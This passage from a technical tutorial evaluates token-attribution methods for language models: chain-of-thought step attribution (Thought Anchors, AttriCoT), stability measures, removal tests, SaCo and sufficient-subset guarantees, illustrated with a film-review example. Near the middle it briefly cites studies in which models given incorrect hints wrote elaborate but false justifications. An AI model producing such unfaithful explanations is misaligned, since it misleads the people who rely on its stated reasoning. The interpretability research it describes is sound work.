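Here $w^{(0)}$ is the token's score for the answer, $w^{(1)}$ is its score for the reasoning, and $\rho$ is the share of the first pass that went to the reasoning. In the last column of the table, $\rho$ is 0.90. If "X = 7" gets 0.40 in the second pass, its final score is 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.37, close to its score when the model answers directly.

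On four versions of the variable-tracking task, FlashTrace put between 51% and 76% of the important tokens in the top 10%, compared with 17% to 25% for the best of the other methods. The extra pass may not be responsible for this. In a separate test on multi-step questions, the researchers removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured the effect on the model's output. The results were almost the same with zero, one, two or three extra passes (0.209, 0.205, 0.206 and 0.209 on one measure, where lower is better). More passes moved score from the reasoning to the prompt, but on this test the scores didn't become a better guide to what the model depended on.

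### Measuring the effect of each reasoning step

Another approach is to score the written steps. Leo Gao's 2023 post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* suggested using Shapley values for this. It noted that models sometimes seem to ignore parts of what they have written, and that larger models appear to do so more often. More recent work uses whole sentences and many more steps.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, with an average of 144 sentences. To measure how much a sentence mattered, they had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the final answers:

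$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

$S$ is the original sentence, and $A$ is the final answer when the model keeps $S$. $T$ is the sentence the model writes in place of $S$, and $A'$ is the answer that follows. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different the two sets of answers are. The condition $T \not\approx S$ leaves out attempts in which the model wrote much the same sentence again, since we can learn little from them about what would happen without $S$.

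Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects, ahead of those that recalled facts or did calculations. With an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, calculations appear to matter most. Bogdan and colleagues argue that this method misses the influence of plans, because a calculation may be the inevitable result of a decision made much earlier.

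One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model was on track to answer 20, by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. Its 13th sentence was a plan to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rose sharply at that sentence when measured by resampling, but not when the model had to answer immediately, because it hadn't done the conversion yet.

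The researchers also measured how much one sentence influenced another by blocking the model's attention to the earlier one. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given that the two methods capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. Even so, the two methods could lead to quite different splits of the sentences into high and low.

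Resampling is expensive, because the model has to finish its solution hundreds of times for each sentence. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It keeps the written solution fixed, removes one piece of the prompt or reasoning at a time, and measures how likely the model finds each later piece. It then fits a linear equation for every piece $t$ of the output:

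$$\log p(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_u \beta_{u,t}\, z_u$$

The left side is the average log-probability of the tokens in piece $t$. Each $z_u$ is 1 if the earlier piece $u$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\beta_{u,t}$ is the score of piece $u$ for piece $t$. When the method removes only one piece at a time and adds no penalty for large scores, $\beta_{u,t}$ is the leave-one-out score. One run of the model shows how a removal affects every later piece, so 100 pieces need only about 100 runs, even though there are thousands of pairs.

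Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT with four reasoning models on five datasets. They removed the highest-scoring pieces, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measured how much less likely the later text became. AttriCoT beat the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. On grade-school mathematics problems, it beat the better version of that method by between 3% and 19%. The test favours AttriCoT, because its scores measure the effect of removal on the same log-probabilities.

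Wei and colleagues asked language models, including one with 120 billion parameters, to read the solutions and rank the earlier pieces by importance. For one of the reasoning models, the best of these rankings scored 136, compared with 231 for AttriCoT. The pieces that the language models ranked highly were often not the ones whose removal had the most effect.

AttriCoT also shows when the prompt matters. The prompt's influence was strongest on the first steps, then declined, and usually rose again somewhere between the middle of the output and four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models were checking their answers against the question, but haven't confirmed this. If they are right, a condition in the prompt could have little direct effect on the final answer but a large effect on the check that made the model change it. A single high or low label for the condition's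 contribution to the final answer would miss its effect on the check.

Both methods give better evidence about reasoning than labels on the prompt do, because they identify which written steps affect later ones. Bogdan and colleagues draw their results from only ten problems and acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle steps that several routes could have led to. AttriCoT removes steps one at a time, so it has the same difficulty with redundant steps, which are common in long solutions with repeated checks.

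Neither method shows how the model produced a step. Suppose a model writes "3 × 5 = 15" and then answers 15. If removing that line makes the answer much less likely, the answer depends on the line. But the model could have produced the 15 in that line by recalling it, by adding 5 three times, or by copying it from a hint in the prompt. Wei and colleagues say that they don't address the model's internal reasoning, and they cite earlier studies in which models given incorrect hints wrote elaborate but false justifications for their answers.

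## How can a high and low split be tested before anyone relies on it?

Anyone who relies on the labels assumes that they would survive small changes to the analysis, and that the model depends more on the high tokens than on the low ones. We can check both assumptions, mostly with ordinary runs of the model:

1. Choose the output, the attribution method, the tokens to include and k before looking at any labels.
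2. Plot the scores from highest to lowest and see where the cut-off falls.
3. Repeat the analysis with other seeds, baselines, score transformations and values of k, and measure how much the high sets overlap.
4. Remove the high tokens, then separately keep only the high tokens, and compare both results with random sets of the same size.
5. Remove all the low tokens together and leave the rest of the prompt in place.
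6. Report the scores beside the labels, or report that there is no clear split.

The plot is easy to make and can reveal a problem. In the film review, the cut-off falls in the 0.25-wide gap between "slow" at 0.45 and "ending" at 0.20. But the gap between "superb" and "slow" is 0.45 wide, so the largest gap in the scores is inside the high cluster. As we saw, the second-best split is also nearly as good as the best one. Formal tests for the number of groups have little power on a prompt this short, but a near tie between splits is reason enough to expect unstable labels.

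### Do the same tokens come out high again?

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two high sets $A$ and $B$. It is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the film review, clustering the absolute scores labels "slow" and "superb" high, while clustering the squared scores labels only "superb" high. The two sets share one word out of two, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. Clustering the logarithms instead labels five words high, including both of the original two, so the index with the original set is 2/5, or 0.4. Two random pairs from the nine words would have an average index of about 0.16.

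The variations should be ones you would have been willing to use for the original split. Sampled Shapley values depend on a random seed, which can be varied, but for integrated gradients, which don't, it makes more sense to vary the baseline. An average overlap doesn't show which tokens changed labels, so it's also worth recording how often each token is high.

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, work out how noise affects the order of the scores. Suppose tokens $i$ and $j$ have average scores $\mu_i > \mu_j$ over many runs, with variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ and independent noise. Then:

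$$P(j \text{ scores at least as high as } i) \le \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}$$

If every score in the film review had a standard deviation of 0.05, "ending" would score at least as high as "slow" in at most 8% of runs. With normally distributed noise, this would happen in about one run in 5,000. That is reassuring for top-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores. But k-means also uses the distances between them, and the same noise would move "slow" into the low cluster in about two runs out of five.

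To measure stability, Conti and colleagues run the attribution method many times on one input, turn each run's scores into a set, and count how often a reference set comes back exactly. The reference can be the set that the average scores give. They make the sets with top-n selection or a share of the total, but k-means would work too. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that return the reference set $R$, the weight of evidence for it is:

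$$\text{woe} = \log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}, \qquad p_0 = \frac{1}{2^{|R|}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that every token in $R$ is relevant if a coin toss decides each one. If 30 of 50 runs return both "slow" and "superb", the odds are 1.5, compared with starting odds of 1/3, and the weight of evidence is log 4.5, or about 1.5. The weight is infinite if every run returns the set.

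A set can get a positive weight even if it rarely recurs, though. For a set of five tokens, $p_0$ is 1/32, so one that recurs in only 10% of runs still gets a weight of 1.2. The share of runs in which the set recurs is easier to interpret. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that requiring an exact match may be too strict, and the average Jaccard index is a simple way to count partial matches.

One comparison of SHAP and LIME used 50 cases from each of four datasets. SHAP returned the same set of features on every run for 25 to 50 cases per dataset, and LIME for 0 to 11. But a method can be consistent without being right. In another test, a model predicted who survived the Titanic, and the reference set was sex and ticket class. SHAP chose exactly these two features on every run for 23 passengers and on no run for the other 27. It may have been right about those 27, since age could have mattered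 more for some people, but repeating the runs can't show whether it was.

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, test each feature separately. Their method, MeTFA, makes several slightly altered copies of the input, scores the features in each copy, pools the scores to find a cut-off, and counts how often each feature scores above it. MeTFA is a close precedent for splitting scores with k-means because it sets the cut-off with Jenks natural breaks for two groups.

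If a feature's median score were at the cut-off, its score would land above the cut-off about half the time, like a fair coin landing heads. Ten tosses give nine or more heads 1.1% of the time and eight or more 5.5% of the time. At the usual 5% level, a feature must therefore score above the cut-off in at least nine of ten copies to count as important, and in at most one to count as unimportant. MeTFA labels the rest "undecided". Five copies are the minimum, but Gan and colleagues use ten by default because five left too few features with a significant result.

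The "undecided" label is worth adopting. The test allows for noise in a feature's score but treats the cut-off as known, so it could miss the near tie in the film review. Clustering each run separately avoids this problem. For text, Gan and colleagues made the copies by replacing each word with a synonym half the time, and didn't require the model's prediction to stay the same. Discarding copies that change the prediction is better, because their scores explain a different prediction.

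### Removing the high tokens and keeping only them

Comprehensiveness measures how the model's prediction changes when we remove the selected tokens, and sufficiency measures how it changes when we keep only those tokens. Both scores mean little unless we compare them with scores for random sets of the same size, because removing any two words from a nine-word review might affect the prediction.

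The film review has only 36 pairs of words, so we can try them all. A longer prompt has too many possible sets, so we have to draw a random sample. *ICE* (2026), a method for evaluating explanations of language models, uses randomisation tests with 50 repetitions, which take 50 times as much computation as a single measurement. If a high set does better than all 50 random sets, the chance that another random set would do the same is about 1 in 51.

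If a high set based on absolute scores mixes supporting and opposing tokens, we should test the two directions separately, because their effects partly cancel. If the effects of the words add up, removing "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.90, but removing both "superb" and "slow" lowers it by only 0.45. Seven of the 36 pairs combine "superb" with a word other than "slow", and all seven would appear to matter more than the high set. In the separate tests, removing "superb" should lower the probability more than removing any other single word does, and removing "slow" should raise it the most.

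The two tests can disagree, and the combination is informative. In this table, "large" and "preserved" mean in comparison with random sets:

| Removing the high tokens | Keeping only the high tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large change | Output preserved | The model depends on the high tokens as a group |
| Large change | Output lost | The high tokens need some of the low ones |
| Little change | Output preserved | The low tokens contain a substitute |
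| Little change | Output lost | The labels don't match what the model depends on |

Removing all the low tokens is the same as keeping only the high ones if we clustered every token. The two tests differ if we left some tokens out of the clustering, such as the instructions or the start-of-text token. Those tokens should stay in place, because deleting the instruction to classify a review, for example, could make the model fail for a reason unrelated to the labels. Removing the low tokens together also catches any that can replace each other, which removing them one at a time could miss.

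A failed test could be the fault of the scores or of the cut-off. To check the scores directly, we can use a measure called infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes. For the removal of random sets $R$, it becomes:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R} a_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(x \setminus R)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The sum is the fall in output that the scores predict, and the rest is the actual fall. In the earlier "or" example, the Shapley values predict that removing *a* lowers the output by 0.5, but the output doesn't fall. Moving the cut-off between high and low can't correct this kind of error.

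### Why removal tests can mislead

Removing tokens may change a model's output partly because the remaining text is unusual. With only the high tokens left, the film review reads "slow superb". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for large language models. A model may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment word is removed, because it relies on what it learned in training.

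A partial remedy is to remove the whole review and check the probability the model gives "positive". If it is still 0.80, then getting 0.85 with only the high set is very little evidence that those tokens matter.

The result also depends on what takes the place of the removed content. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied this with a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches of each scan in order of attribution score and averaged the model's confidence along the way. Lower values are better, because confidence should fall quickly when the important patches go first. These are the results for three of the attribution methods and for a random order:

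| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches are painted black, the methods look no better than a random order. Attention masking instead stops the model from attending to a patch. Poolpol and colleagues recommend it because it separates the methods clearly from random. They also stress that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement, but the differences between the top two are small compared with the uncertainty. The gap between each method and random is the more important result.

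The researchers also recommend comparing methods of the same kind, because some explain one class while others, such as raw attention, produce the same map whatever the class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. A token method that isn't tied to the chosen output has the same disadvantage. The study covers one model with an accuracy of only 57%, so its ranking of methods may not hold for other models.

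For text, *ICE* compares deleting tokens with replacing them with other text, and finds that measured faithfulness depends on which method is used. Replacement text looks more natural, but it may carry some of the same information as the original, which would make the removed tokens seem less important than they were. Since neither method is neutral, it makes sense to use at least two and trust a result only if they agree.

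### Keeping the amount of text equal

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined a "soft" test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how well the output is preserved. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, which can also skew comparisons between attribution methods.

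On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores got the better result, 0.132 against 0.089, apparently because they left more of the review intact. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

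Here $s_i$ is a score between 0 and 1. The test was repeated for shares from 5% to 95%, using eight attribution methods, two language models and five datasets. When the test kept high-scoring tokens, random scores now had the lowest average on both models. When it removed them, three of the eight methods still averaged below random scores on one model, and two did on the other.

Most methods beat random scores only when the test used more than half of the tokens. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had ranked the top tokens in the wrong order. Either explanation is a reason for caution with k-means, because the high cluster often contains a fifth of the tokens or fewer.

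The researchers' own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. It had the best average for both models on the removal version of the test, but not on the version that kept high-scoring tokens. They chose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model based on its results on these same measures, which gives it an advantage.

Huang and Chan ran the tests under two protocols. With dynamic routing, the model recalculates its attention after the change, while with fixed routing it reuses the attention from the full prompt. Suppose two sentences give the date of a battle and we remove the one the model was using. The model can shift its attention to the other sentence only under dynamic routing. Dynamic routing is therefore the right choice for predicting what happens if someone edits the prompt, but fixed routing is closer to what the model used in the original run.

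### SaCo and two clusters

Many removal tests take away the top tenth of the input, then the next tenth, and so on. By the time the low-scoring parts go, little is left for them to affect. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed a measure called SaCo that avoids this. It divides an image into equal groups by score, removes each group separately from the intact image, and checks every pair of groups to see whether the one with the higher score had the larger effect:

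$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} |w_{ij}|}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the difference between the two groups' scores, positive if the effects are in the expected order and negative if they aren't. $F$ ranges from −1 to 1. Random scores got an $F$ near zero on all three image datasets that Wu and colleagues tried, but they did as well as some real attribution methods on the usual removal measures.

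With two clusters there is only one pair to compare, so $F$ can only be 1 or −1. K-means clusters are also usually unequal in size. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) describes SaCo with the mean score of each group instead of the total, which suits unequal clusters better. But removing a large cluster can still have a large effect just because it contains more tokens.

In the film review, the seven low words together contribute more to the probability than "slow" and "superb" do. If the effects of the words add up, $F$ is therefore −1, the worst possible value, even though "superb" matters more than any other word.

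To use SaCo fairly here, we would divide the low tokens into groups as large as the high cluster and test supporting and opposing tokens separately. The number of groups should also stay the same across comparisons, because $F$ can change with it. For the highest-scoring method in Wu and colleagues' tests, $F$ fell from 0.60 with five groups to 0.37 with twenty.

### Building a set with a guarantee

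Instead of splitting the scores and then testing the labels, we can search for a set of tokens that passes a test by construction.

Anchors looks for a short set of words that keeps the prediction the same when the other words change. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) presents an early version. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default for text is to find the shortest set $A$ that meets this condition:

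$$\text{Prec}(A) \ge 1 - \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.05$$

The precision, $\text{Prec}(A)$, is the probability that an altered copy of the text gets the same prediction if it still contains every word in $A$. We can only estimate it by sampling, so the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small chance of error that the user accepts (*MAnchors*, 2025). The guarantee applies only to copies altered in the chosen way.

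The search takes many runs of the model because it estimates the precision of many candidate sets. Estimating one set's precision to within 0.05 with 95% confidence can take about 740 runs, although the search uses fewer on clearly bad candidates. Checking a high set we already have takes far fewer runs. If we keep the high tokens, alter the rest at random 59 times and get the same prediction every time, we can be 95% confident that the precision is at least 95%.

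*What made you do this?* (2018) introduced sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of tokens that alone keep the model's output above a chosen level. The method masks one token at a time, each time choosing the token whose loss lowers the output least. It then adds tokens back, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the chosen level. It sets those tokens aside and repeats the search on the rest until they can't reach that level together.

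This can distinguish cases that Shapley values can't. With a required output of 1, the earlier "or" rule gives two sets, one containing a and the other b, while the "and" rule gives a single set containing both. The number of runs grows with the square of the length because each step tries every remaining token, so nine tokens need about 45 runs and 1,000 tokens need about 500,000. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) uses gradients to mask many pixels at once, which is much faster. The resulting sets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

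Even when a set of tokens is sufficient for a model's answer, restoring more of the input can change that answer. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which a model recognised a goldfish from the quarter of an image with the highest SHAP scores. Adding one more patch changed its answer to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

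Their method guarantees that this won't happen for small additions. It replaces the model with a smoothed version, which averages the model's outputs over copies of the input that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the smoothed model's probabilities for its top two classes when it sees only the high set, we can add up to $r$ low features without changing the prediction:

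$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

With probabilities calculated from the full input, the same formula gives how many low tokens we can safely remove. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1/4 and the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. Then $r$ is 1.6, so the guarantee covers one token. Even if the model were certain, the guarantee would cover only two. A smaller $\lambda$ covers more tokens but hides more of the input, which lowers accuracy.

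Each prediction also takes 64 runs in the standard setting, and the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original one. The guarantee is also very conservative: when Xue and colleagues tried to break the labels with a standard attack, the prediction often stayed the same even after as much as half of the input was changed. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers a probabilistic guarantee that works with any attribution method and doesn't need heavy smoothing.

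### When to report no clear split

It's best to decide what would count as a failure before testing. For example, we might call a token high only if it is in the high cluster in at least 90% of runs, and keep the high set only if it does better than 95% of random sets on both removal tests. These thresholds are conventions, but fixing them in advance prevents us from adjusting them to keep a split we like.

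With the noise assumed earlier, a report on the film review might look like this:

| Word | Signed score | Runs in the high cluster | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 | all | high |
| slow | −0.45 | about 60% | undecided |
| the other seven | 0.01 to 0.20 | almost none | low |

For "It starts at nine", the report should give the scores with a note that no word had much influence. If labels throughout a prompt change from run to run, or if random sets of tokens do as well as the high set, the scores with the note "no clear split" are more useful than labels.
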